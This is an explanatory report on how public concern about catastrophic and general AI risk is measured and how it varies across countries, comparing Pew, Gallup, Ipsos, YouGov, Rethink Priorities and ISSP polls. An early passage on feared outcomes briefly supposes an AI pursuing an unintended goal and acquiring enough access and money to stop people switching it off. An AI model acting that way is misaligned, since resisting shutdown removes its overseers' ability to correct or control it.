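# Public concern about catastrophic AI risk across countries: how it varies, what drives it, and what it means for international governance

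## What counts as public concern about catastrophic AI risk?

Public concern about catastrophic AI risk is the worry among non-experts that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on the largest scale. Polling organisations measure it by surveying samples of a country's adults. Such surveys became common in 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Pollsters now ask about AI in general in dozens of countries, but about catastrophe in far fewer.

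Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass deaths, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Extinction risk covers only the last of these. The difference matters when reading polls, because someone who fears that humans will survive but permanently lose control to AI could truthfully tell a pollster that they do not expect AI to end the human race.

### What people might be afraid of

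The feared outcomes differ in who or what causes the harm. In cases of misuse, people cause it using AI systems that follow their instructions. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to help make a new virus, or a ruling party might use AI surveillance to make its power permanent.

Loss of control is a different fear, and it could happen without anyone intending it. Developers might train a system towards one goal, but it ends up pursuing a slightly different one. By the time anyone notices, it could have enough access to computers and money to stop people from switching it off.

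People could also lose influence gradually. Companies, armies and ministries might hand decisions to AI one at a time, because it does each job better or more cheaply, until people can no longer control the overall direction. This might involve no attack and have no specific date, which makes it hard to put into a survey question. *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection by the Australian research group Ready Research, sorts 1,785 poll questions into 37 groups. Several groups concern extinction, and one concerns loss of control to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but none is about a gradual loss of influence.

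Answers differ when pollsters ask about the outcomes separately. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans.

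### Five things that polls measure

Polls on AI measure at least five different things: general concern, the perceived likelihood of catastrophe, worry about catastrophe, salience, and support for a policy. Headlines tend to report them all as measures of the same public mood.

General concern is worry about AI overall. The best-known question on it comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. People can be more concerned because of fake videos, a threatened job or a dislike of chatbots, so the 52% figure does not by itself show fear of catastrophe.

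Secondhand reports of a survey can also easily omit the middle answer. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example from Britain's Office for National Statistics. The largest group of British adults, 43%, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% thought the risks were greater and 14% thought the benefits were. A report that gave only the last two figures would show two pessimists for every optimist and leave out the largest group.

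Perceived likelihood is a belief about what will happen, and poll results on it depend on how high a probability the question's wording implies. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% called human extinction because of AI likely. In September, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could honestly reject the word "likely" and accept "moderate risk".

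People's concern about a catastrophe need not match how likely they think it is. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and another 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Respondents can reasonably base their answer to such a question on either how likely they think extinction is or how terrible it would be, so a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still be "very concerned". In a follow-up poll that month, YouGov found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more Americans, so the 46% does not show that AI stood out among people's fears.

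Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. In Jain's poll, voters picked their top two issues, and just 6% picked AI. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, nearly all left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and picked AI. Roughly 4% therefore picked AI without calling extinction likely, so something else about AI must have led them to choose it. Jain's headline claim that the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely but didn't pick AI "don't care" is too strong. With only two choices, a voter who is short of rent money can leave out many issues they care about.

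The last of the five is support for a policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. People can want such standards because they worry about fraud or what chatbots tell children, even if they never think about extinction. Support also depends on the policy proposed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

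Dreksler and colleagues similarly distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into the others. They classified 88% of the questions in 189 studies of public opinion on AI as being about thoughts or beliefs, 7% about behaviour and 4% about emotion. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found writers using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things.

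The answers of an invented respondent, Rosa, a nurse in Porto, show how the five kinds of question differ. She is equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life, because it reads X-rays well but fills her phone with junk content. She thinks human extinction through AI is unlikely, perhaps a one in fifty chance, but she is very concerned about it because she considers those odds far too high for such an event. Her top two issues are housing and hospital staffing. She strongly supports independent safety standards. By accurately quoting different answers, one newspaper could count Rosa among people terrified of AI and another could count her among people who see little danger.

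### How a thousand people stand for a country

A sample is the group of people who answer a survey. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. This is more expensive than using an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys on the internet. Pollsters often set quotas for a panel, meaning target numbers for each sex, age group and so on, so that it resembles the country. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had this information, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or other adjustments, and 43% used online samples with neither.

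Pollsters use weighting to correct a sample that doesn't match the population. If graduates make up 35% of a country's adults but 50% of respondents, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured and that some respondents have. Online panels in poorer countries over-represent urban, educated and connected people, and if a panel includes no villagers without internet access, weighting cannot add their views.

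The margin of error expresses how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults. For a simple random sample of that size, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,330), or 2.7 percentage points, where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.25 to an even split of opinion, which gives the largest margin. Weighting increases the variance of the estimate, by a factor of 1.68 according to the Annenberg researchers, and 2.7 × √1.68 gives the 3.5 points they published. If a result is 50%, the figure for all American adults probably lies between 46.5% and 53.5%.

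When two countries' survey results each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 5 points, so a ranking that separates them by two or three points may not reflect a real difference. The margin of error covers only random error, not the effects of question wording and order. By the simple formula, YouGov's 20,810 respondents would give a margin below one point, but the formula assumes a random sample, and a larger sample does not help if the people who join survey panels differ from those who never would.

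Pollsters often summarize results from many countries with a country median, which is the middle figure when the countries are ranked by percentage. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew's study of 25 countries, reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. That was the figure for the Netherlands, which ranked thirteenth. Each country counts once, so India, with 1.4 billion people, affects the median no more than Hungary, with fewer than ten million. The median therefore describes the typical country rather than the typical person worldwide. Pew takes the median for each answer separately, so its three figures (34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, 16% more excited) need not add up to 100%.

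### The main international surveys

Pew surveys people around the world every spring. Its 2025 round on AI covered 25 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a 2026 round covering 37. In 2025, interviewers telephoned people in 13 high-income countries and visited them in person in ten others, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. In Australia and the United States, Pew used panels of randomly selected members. Pew has asked Americans its question about concern and excitement since November 2021.

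The market research company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, mostly through online panels. The 2025 edition surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries (Stanford HAI, 2026), and the 2026 edition covered 32 countries. The list of countries changes from year to year, so the overall figure can change because countries joined or left. Ipsos (2026) therefore compares 2026 with 2025 using only the 28 countries that took part in both. Unlike Pew, Ipsos asks separately whether AI products make people nervous and whether they make them excited. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos (2026) notes that often the same people feel both.

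Gallup has the widest reach. In 2026, in partnership with Microsoft, its World Poll is asking people in more than 140 countries about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes to it, through telephone and face-to-face interviews. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains that a question that is easy for people in one country may confuse people in another, because familiarity with AI varies so much. Pew found, for example, that 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI in 2025, compared with 12% of Kenyans.

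YouGov, a British firm, polls members of its own online panel. One of its AI studies surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, and the firm has repeated its extinction question periodically in the United States since 2023. Public First, a London research company that polls mainly online, surveyed people in 15 countries in June 2026. GZERO Media reported that these included Japan, Germany, the United States, Nigeria, Indonesia and Vietnam, and that the survey covered AI alongside other global worries such as migration and energy security.

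Surveys cover catastrophic AI risk much less than AI in general. Ready Research's collection has 161 questions on people's general feelings about AI, from 37 countries, but only 13 on concern about extinction or catastrophe, from ten countries. Of the academic studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% were about the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries. Our World in Data, a research site that charts global trends, points out that comparable survey data over long periods are rare everywhere.

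### Why compare countries at all

Although the data are patchy, it makes sense to study public concern across countries because AI models cross borders. A company in California can sell the same model in Nairobi and Warsaw on the day of release, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. An engineered virus or an AI system that had escaped its developers' control would not stop at a national border either.

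A government can regulate the companies on its own territory and still leave its citizens exposed to what companies elsewhere build. Strict rules in a single country may also push development towards places with looser ones. Effective rules need several governments, including those of the countries where the leading developers work. An elected government that agrees to such rules has to defend them at home, so it matters a good deal whether voters fear a catastrophe or merely dislike chatbots.

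## How much do the answers depend on the way the question is asked?

In April 2023, either 4% or 46% of Americans appeared to take seriously the idea that AI could end humanity, depending on the question. YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI. Both figures are more than three years old and are a poor guide to how worried Americans are now. But pollsters still use these kinds of question, and the 2023 polls show how one public answered several of them within about two months.

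### Rethink Priorities' two American polls

For its April poll, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults through Prolific, an online pool of study participants. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted the answers of each type of person and weighted those predictions, rather than the raw answers, by each type's share of the adult population.

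One poll asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years, and again within the next 50. Nine per cent thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely", the lowest option on the scale. Rethink Priorities reported in June that 66% had chosen it, presumably for the ten-year question. YouGov's figure that same month was far higher, with 44% calling extinction through AI very or somewhat likely. YouGov set no time limit, so its respondents may have had the distant future in mind.

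On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults from the same pool. This time it asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered exactly zero.

In April about two-thirds of the public called extinction "not at all likely", but in June half put the chance at 15% or more. Part of the difference is that the June question asked about the period to 2100, which was 77 years away. Another part is the move from words to numbers, since someone who puts the chance at 1% may well tick "not at all likely" but would type 1 into a box. The June survey also asked respondents for their opinion of the CAIS statement, days after its publication, which may have made extinction seem a more serious possibility.

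Probably few respondents had a number in mind before they saw the question. The researchers warned that people can give a percentage without properly understanding what it implies, and that answers could depend heavily on the wording and the answer options. A respondent with no idea might type 50 to mean only that it could go either way.

### Why the mean was so much higher than the median

Suppose that ten people answer the June question with 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 85%. The mean is 26%, the median is 15% (halfway between 10 and 20), and the most common answer is 1%. All three match Rethink Priorities' figures.

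If the person who said 85 had said 25 instead, the mean would fall to 20%, but the median would stay at 15% because it is just the middle answer. Nobody can answer below zero, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can lower the mean only a little, while a person who thinks it nearly certain can raise it a lot. A distribution with mostly low answers and a long tail of high ones is called skewed.

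A newspaper could accurately report either that Americans on average put the chance of extinction at 26% or that 87% of them thought there was some chance. But most gave a figure below 26%, and the 87% includes everyone who answered 1%. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution instead of a single summary figure.

### Naming AI, or waiting for people to name it

The 4% figure comes from the April poll, which asked people to choose the likeliest cause of extinction from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 42%, and AI came last among the specific causes, behind pandemics at 8%. The poll counted only first choices, so someone who thought AI was a close second to nuclear war was counted only under nuclear war, as one of the researchers acknowledged in reply to a reader. The 4% is therefore compatible with YouGov's 44%, because YouGov let people rate each threat separately.

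An open question does not suggest any threats to respondents. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Nine per cent named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked a similar open question earlier, about 7% of American and about 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

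When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them pick up to three causes, about 17% picked AI. When Rethink Priorities asked an open question, about half that share named it. The polls were a year apart, but the gap is probably larger than it looks, because nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average. The extra answers should have produced more mentions of every threat, and climate change did rise from 38% on the list to 58% in the open question. Rethink Priorities suggested that the idea of AI as a threat may not occur to people until they read it, or that it may occur to them but seem too silly to write down. Either way, the list question measures how many people will accept AI as a threat when a pollster suggests it, while the open question is closer to measuring how many already have it in mind.

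### YouGov rewrites its own question

YouGov's first extinction question, which it put to 20,810 adults, drew criticism on social media and in the press. The question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", so critics could reasonably say that respondents had already heard that AI was dangerous.

So between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov ran the poll again, with 1,000 adult citizens and several changes. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about risks later. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, and it listed AI with eight other threats. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were.

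The result hardly changed in the new poll, where 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% before. The criticism of the question order was fair, but the order had not produced the combined 46%.

But the new list made the 46% easier to interpret. AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, which suggests that many people will express some concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than the 46% concerned about AI causing it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than the broader event that includes it.

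YouGov also tested wording directly, by giving each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included supporters' fears and 60% when it included both sides' arguments. About 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error is more than five points and the differences could be due to chance.

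The way a question describes AI may matter more. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspected made people imagine hostile machines. Monmouth also offered fewer answers, and the two polls had different samples, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

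### What a middle answer does

Pollsters can offer a middle answer or make people take a side. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited respondents. He singled out two, by Pew and Gallup, for offering a middle answer, and only 9% chose the positive answer in each. In Quinnipiac's March poll, where people chose between more good and more harm, 34% expected more good and 55% more harm.

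Whether people can answer "equally" probably explains most of a much larger discrepancy between Google's and Pew's results. Google reports, from surveys it commissions from Ipsos, that 33% of Americans are more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the more excited at between 9% and 11% in every year since 2023. Google's figure is about what a two-sided question would produce, because people who might have chosen "equally" have to pick a side. All five of Roser's surveys had more negative than positive answers, so in the United States the format changes the size of the gap between the two but not its direction.

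### What goes wrong between countries

Comparisons between countries have all these problems and others, starting with how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser excluded every survey that used an opt-in online panel. He cited one such poll in which a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did. Careless or dishonest responses barely affect the result for a view that half the public holds, but they can account for most of the reported support for a view that only one person in twenty sincerely holds, so polls on unusual beliefs about AI are especially vulnerable. The problem may be growing, as *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the new difficulties for American pollsters.

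A single survey can also mix good and poor samples. When Ipsos surveyed 18 countries for Google in autumn 2023, it questioned Americans through a randomly recruited panel, but in the other 17 it used ordinary online panels and "river sampling", which means inviting people while they are browsing the internet. Some of the difference between Americans and others in such a survey may come from the sampling. It isn't clear whether online samples overstate or understate concern. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who rarely use the internet tended, if anything, to be more concerned about AI than frequent users, but in a poor country, many of the people an online panel misses may never have heard of AI.

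Translation adds a source of error that is hard to measure. The English word "concerned" covers everything from mild unease to alarm, and a translator often has to choose a narrower word. Even before translation, people may understand the term "AI" narrowly. When Lau and Nugroho tested Gallup's questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, most people thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now describes common uses and names tools familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but respondents in different countries hear different examples.

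Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This tendency seems to be stronger in some countries than in others, which is a problem for surveys that ask about hope and worry separately. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that across 47 countries, 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of people must have said both. Many of them surely meant it, since there are good reasons for both feelings, but some may just have been agreeing with each question. Pew's question leaves less room for this because it asks people to choose between "more concerned", "more excited" and "equally".

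How pollsters treat people without an opinion can also change a result. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults are concerned, 30% are not and 30% don't know. A pollster who leaves out the last group will report that 57% are concerned. About a fifth of Americans were unsure on each of YouGov's three pause questions, even in a rich country with heavy news coverage. Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the other questions if they have not. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the results, puts awareness at 96% of adults in Singapore and 12% in Malawi. In a sample of 1,000 Malawians, only about 120 would therefore be asked the other questions, and the margin of error would be about nine points.

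Journalists can also get these bases wrong. Gault (2026) wrote in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that a median of 43% used AI tools daily. In fact, 43% is the share who have ever used them, and the share who use them daily is far lower. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) expressed the same result as the 57% who had never used AI.

Finally, a median can change a lot when the list of countries changes. If five countries have 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of people concerned, the median is 40%. If a country at 10% replaces the most worried one, the median falls to 30%. This makes Pew's medians for 2025 and 2026 hard to compare, because its survey grew from 25 countries to 37. The wording of a question can also change from year to year. Pew treats its American results since 2021 as one trend, although the 2021 question included a short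 definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

### Why Pew found concern and Gallup found optimism

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries less than a week apart, and the results seemed to disagree. Lippert's report for Pew was headlined with the finding that more people expected AI to cause job losses than growth, and it described growing concern in some places. On Pew's general question, more people have been concerned than excited, by medians of 34% to 16% in 2025 and by 52% to 9% in the United States in 2026. But Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported for Gallup that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

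| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | Whether people have each of several feelings about AI |
| Answers | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | Yes or no to each feeling, such as happy, sad or worried |
| Who answers | National samples of adults | Adults who have heard of AI |
| Countries | 37, up from 25 in 2025 | The first 37 of more than 140 |
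| Interviews | Spring 2026 | 2026 World Poll, still under way |

The interviews took place in the same year, so timing is unlikely to explain much, and the questions explain more. Gallup had tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but dropped the question because people objected to choosing. One Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". In the final questionnaire she could say yes to both, and Gallup would count her in both the positive and negative groups.

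The Dutch results show how many people can have both positive and negative feelings about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 34% of Dutch adults were more concerned than excited. Gallup's result looks far more negative, with 67% of Dutch adults who had heard of AI saying they were worried. But the Netherlands is also among the 34 countries where positive feelings were more common than negative ones, so more than 67% must have had at least one positive feeling. Together the two groups add up to more than 134%, so at least a third of these adults had feelings of both kinds. Pew's question instead makes people say which feeling is stronger or that the two are equal.

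Mixed feelings can explain only part of the difference between the Gallup and Pew results. Across Gallup's countries, a median of 72% of people had at least one positive feeling about AI and 41% had at least one negative one. In a country with exactly those figures, at least 31% would have a positive feeling and no negative one, about twice Pew's 2025 median of 16% who were more excited than concerned. Much of the gap between 31% and 16% probably arises because Gallup's positive category is much broader. Its most common positive feeling was curiosity, and a person can be curious about AI without being excited about it or expecting it to turn out well. The negative categories are similar, since Gallup's most common negative feeling, worry, is close to Pew's "concerned".

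The surveys also cover different countries. At least 15 of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey were high-income, and in 2026 Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup classed only seven of its 37 countries as wealthy and Western, and as of September its senior scientist had seen no results for Germany or France. Gallup's balance may therefore become less positive as it adds more European countries, though it will also add poorer ones.

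Gallup and Pew also asked about different consequences of AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of Gallup's countries, but majorities expected it to be good for their country in only 18. Someone can expect AI to help with homework or paperwork and still tell Pew that it will destroy jobs.

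In Gallup's survey the most worried publics were those of the United States (74%), the Netherlands, Canada and Britain, which fits Pew's finding about high-income countries. Changing the question can shift the overall result from worry to hope, but it seems to have much less effect on how countries rank.

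## Which countries are most worried about AI in general?

The United States ranks at or near the top of almost every international comparison of general concern about AI, and other English-speaking countries are usually close behind. The least worried country is harder to identify. In 2025, South Koreans were the least likely of 25 populations surveyed to feel mainly concerned about AI, but a year later they tied with Australians as the most likely of 37 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

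### Pew's 37 countries in 2026

Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (Lippert et al., 2026). TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that a median of 37% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 41% were equally concerned and excited. In a typical country, far fewer people were more excited than concerned.

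In Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% were mainly concerned about AI, 15 points above the median. Israel was the only one of the 37 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Pew found that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, but there are large exceptions in both directions. Israel and South Korea are high-income countries where concern is less common, and South Korea's share of mainly concerned people in 2025 was about a third of the American one. Brazil is a middle-income country, but its share that year was almost as high as the American one. Diego-Rosell reported that Egypt and Palestine were similar exceptions to the pattern of Western worry in Gallup's 2026 results. A country's wealth gives a fair first guess at how worried its people are, but that guess can be badly wrong.

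### The 2025 survey, and what can be compared with it

Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025. The American figures came from a separate survey that June.

Five countries were far above that year's median of 34%. New Space Economy's *New Poll* gives the shares as 50% in the United States and Italy, 49% in Australia, 48% in Brazil and 47% in Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

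The order of the top five countries means very little. Pew interviewed an average of about 1,180 people in each country outside the United States. The margin of error for each is almost three points even before weighting, so Greece could actually have been ahead of Italy. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap of more than 30 points between these five countries and South Korea.

The median rose by three points between 2025 and 2026, but this could easily happen without anyone becoming more concerned, because Pew also added 12 countries. The median is the figure for the 13th of 25 countries, or the 19th of 37. If Pew kept all 25 original countries, nobody in them changed their mind, and every newcomer was more worried than every original country, the new median would be the figure for the country that used to be 7th, which was somewhere between 34% and 47% in 2025. If every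 newcomer was less worried, the median would fall to the figure for the country that used to be 19th.

A safer method is to follow the same country from one survey to the next. In the United States, the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

South Korea also took part in both surveys. Israel was the only country where more people were excited than concerned in 2026, so the share of South Koreans who were mainly excited cannot have been larger than the share who were mainly concerned. If concern there was still near its 2025 level of 16%, then at most about 16% were mainly excited, and at least two-thirds said they were equally concerned and excited or gave no answer. On that assumption, most South Koreans have mixed feelings about AI rather than enthusiasm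 for it, which a ranking by the "more concerned" share alone would not show.

### Expecting AI to take jobs

The 2026 survey also asked how AI would affect the number of jobs in each country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, with 76% in each expecting fewer jobs, followed by the United States at 71%.

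Job losses were the most common expectation in 34 of the 37 countries, TechSpot reported. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected losses. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer, effectively a tie.

Part of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from people who didn't predict that AI would lead to either more or fewer jobs. In the United States, 24% of people said they were unsure or that AI would make little difference. In Nigeria, 47% predicted neither more nor fewer jobs. But the gap remains when these people are left out. Among the rest, about 93% of Americans expected fewer jobs, compared with 49% of Nigerians.

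Within many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. People who had heard a lot about AI were also more pessimistic about jobs. If a low share of people in a poor country expect job losses, that can therefore mean that many have not yet formed an opinion, rather than that they think their jobs are safe.

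Pew Research Center had asked this question before only in the United States. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share expecting more stayed at 5%. The combined share who were unsure or expected little difference fell by the same amount as the share expecting fewer jobs rose.

More people also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, again particularly in high-income countries. But these beliefs about jobs and inequality do not show how people feel about AI overall. Australians and South Koreans are equally likely to expect job losses from AI, but in 2025 Australians were three times as likely to be mainly concerned about it.

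### Worrying about jobs gives a different ranking

Countries rank very differently depending on whether people are asked if they expect job losses or if they worry about them. The best evidence on worry comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed ISSP responses from roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Respondents said how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years.

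On average, about 60% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about AI. The share was among the highest in the Philippines (roughly 82%) and Greece, and among the lowest in Finland (roughly 43%) and Lithuania. In the United States it was 68%. Most countries were close together in the middle, and the researchers advised against ranking them by small differences.

The Philippines had the most worried public in the ISSP survey, but in Pew's survey more Filipinos were unsure about job losses than expected them. Both results can be true, because people can be very worried about something they aren't sure will happen. The questions also differed, as the ISSP asked about a shorter period, included machines and computer programs, and suggested the unwelcome outcome to respondents, whereas Pew also offered the possibilities that AI would create jobs or make little difference.

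A weakness of the ISSP data is that institutes did their interviews at different times, some in late 2022 and others as late as early 2026. Some of the differences between countries may therefore be due to timing, since people in one country may have answered when ChatGPT was new or unreleased and people in another after three years of news about it.

The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* describes another survey with an even starker pattern. Its results are net scores, where a positive number means more people are concerned than unconcerned. Concern over job losses was highest in the Philippines (+61), India (+40), Indonesia (+36), Peru (+33) and Ecuador (+25), and lowest in Estonia (−45), Sweden (−44), Norway (−43), Denmark (−42) and Kazakhstan (−40).

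That is close to the reverse of Pew's finding that people in richer countries are more likely to expect job losses. A Swede might well think that AI will eliminate many jobs and still be calm about it, although the scores alone cannot show this. The scores also do not change steadily with income. Low-income economies scored +7 as a group and middle-income ones 0, while the Philippines and Estonia were 106 points apart. West Asia, at −26, was even less concerned than Western Europe, at −22.

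People may also answer differently about their own jobs than about everyone's. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reported that about half of adult internet users in the United States and China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in South Korea and India. So although Americans are among the most pessimistic about the number of jobs in their country, they are no more pessimistic than Chinese internet users about their own jobs. The Indian figure excludes people who are offline, including many in farming or informal work.

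Young people are often more worried than older people about AI's effect on jobs. In some of the countries Pew surveyed, adults aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to expect job losses. S&P Global similarly found that, among Americans, those under 35 were the most likely to think AI could take their job.

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that 40% to 49% of 18-to-29-year-olds in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Fewer young people worried about their current jobs, at 18% to 31% across the nine countries.

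### How much a person's country matters

Using the ISSP data, Bautista and colleagues calculated that only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. The rest lies between people who live in the same country, even though Finland and the Philippines are 39 points apart.

The two figures are consistent under the standard method for yes-or-no answers. This method assumes that everyone has a position on a hidden scale of worry, and that people say they are worried if they are above a certain point on it. The mathematics of the method fixes the variance within a country (a measure of how spread out its people are) at 3.29. If 5% of the total variance lies between countries, the variance between them is 3.29 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.17, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.42.

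If 60% of people in a typical country are worried, the odds of being worried are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. A country one standard deviation more worried is at 0.83 on this scale, or about 70%, and a country one standard deviation less worried is at roughly zero, or 50%. About two-thirds of countries should fall between 50% and 70%, and a few should fall well outside that range. Differences of 10 or 20 points between countries are therefore compatible with a between-country share of 5%.

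The 5% figure implies that nationality is a poor guide to a person's opinion. Even for Finland and the Philippines, the countries at the two ends of the range, there is a 46% chance that a randomly chosen person from each would both be worried or both be unworried. But governments respond to national totals, and a government with 82% of its public worried about jobs is in a different political position from one with 43%.

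In the ISSP survey, a country's attitude could also depend on what the AI was for. On average, 57% of people were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, and about half with the idea of being operated on by a robot. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and less comfortable than average with driverless cars, but close to the average on robotic surgery. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than most with both cars and surgery. The South Korean result fits the other surveys, in which South Koreans seem fairly relaxed about the technology itself but pessimistic about its effect on jobs. Filipinos were the most concerned on all three questions.

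### Southeast Asia

The Filipino results are surprising because Southeast Asian countries were consistently the most optimistic about AI in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review that brings together several large surveys, including Pew's and the Ipsos AI Monitor. People in North America and Europe had lower expectations and were more sceptical. Southeast Asians also had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

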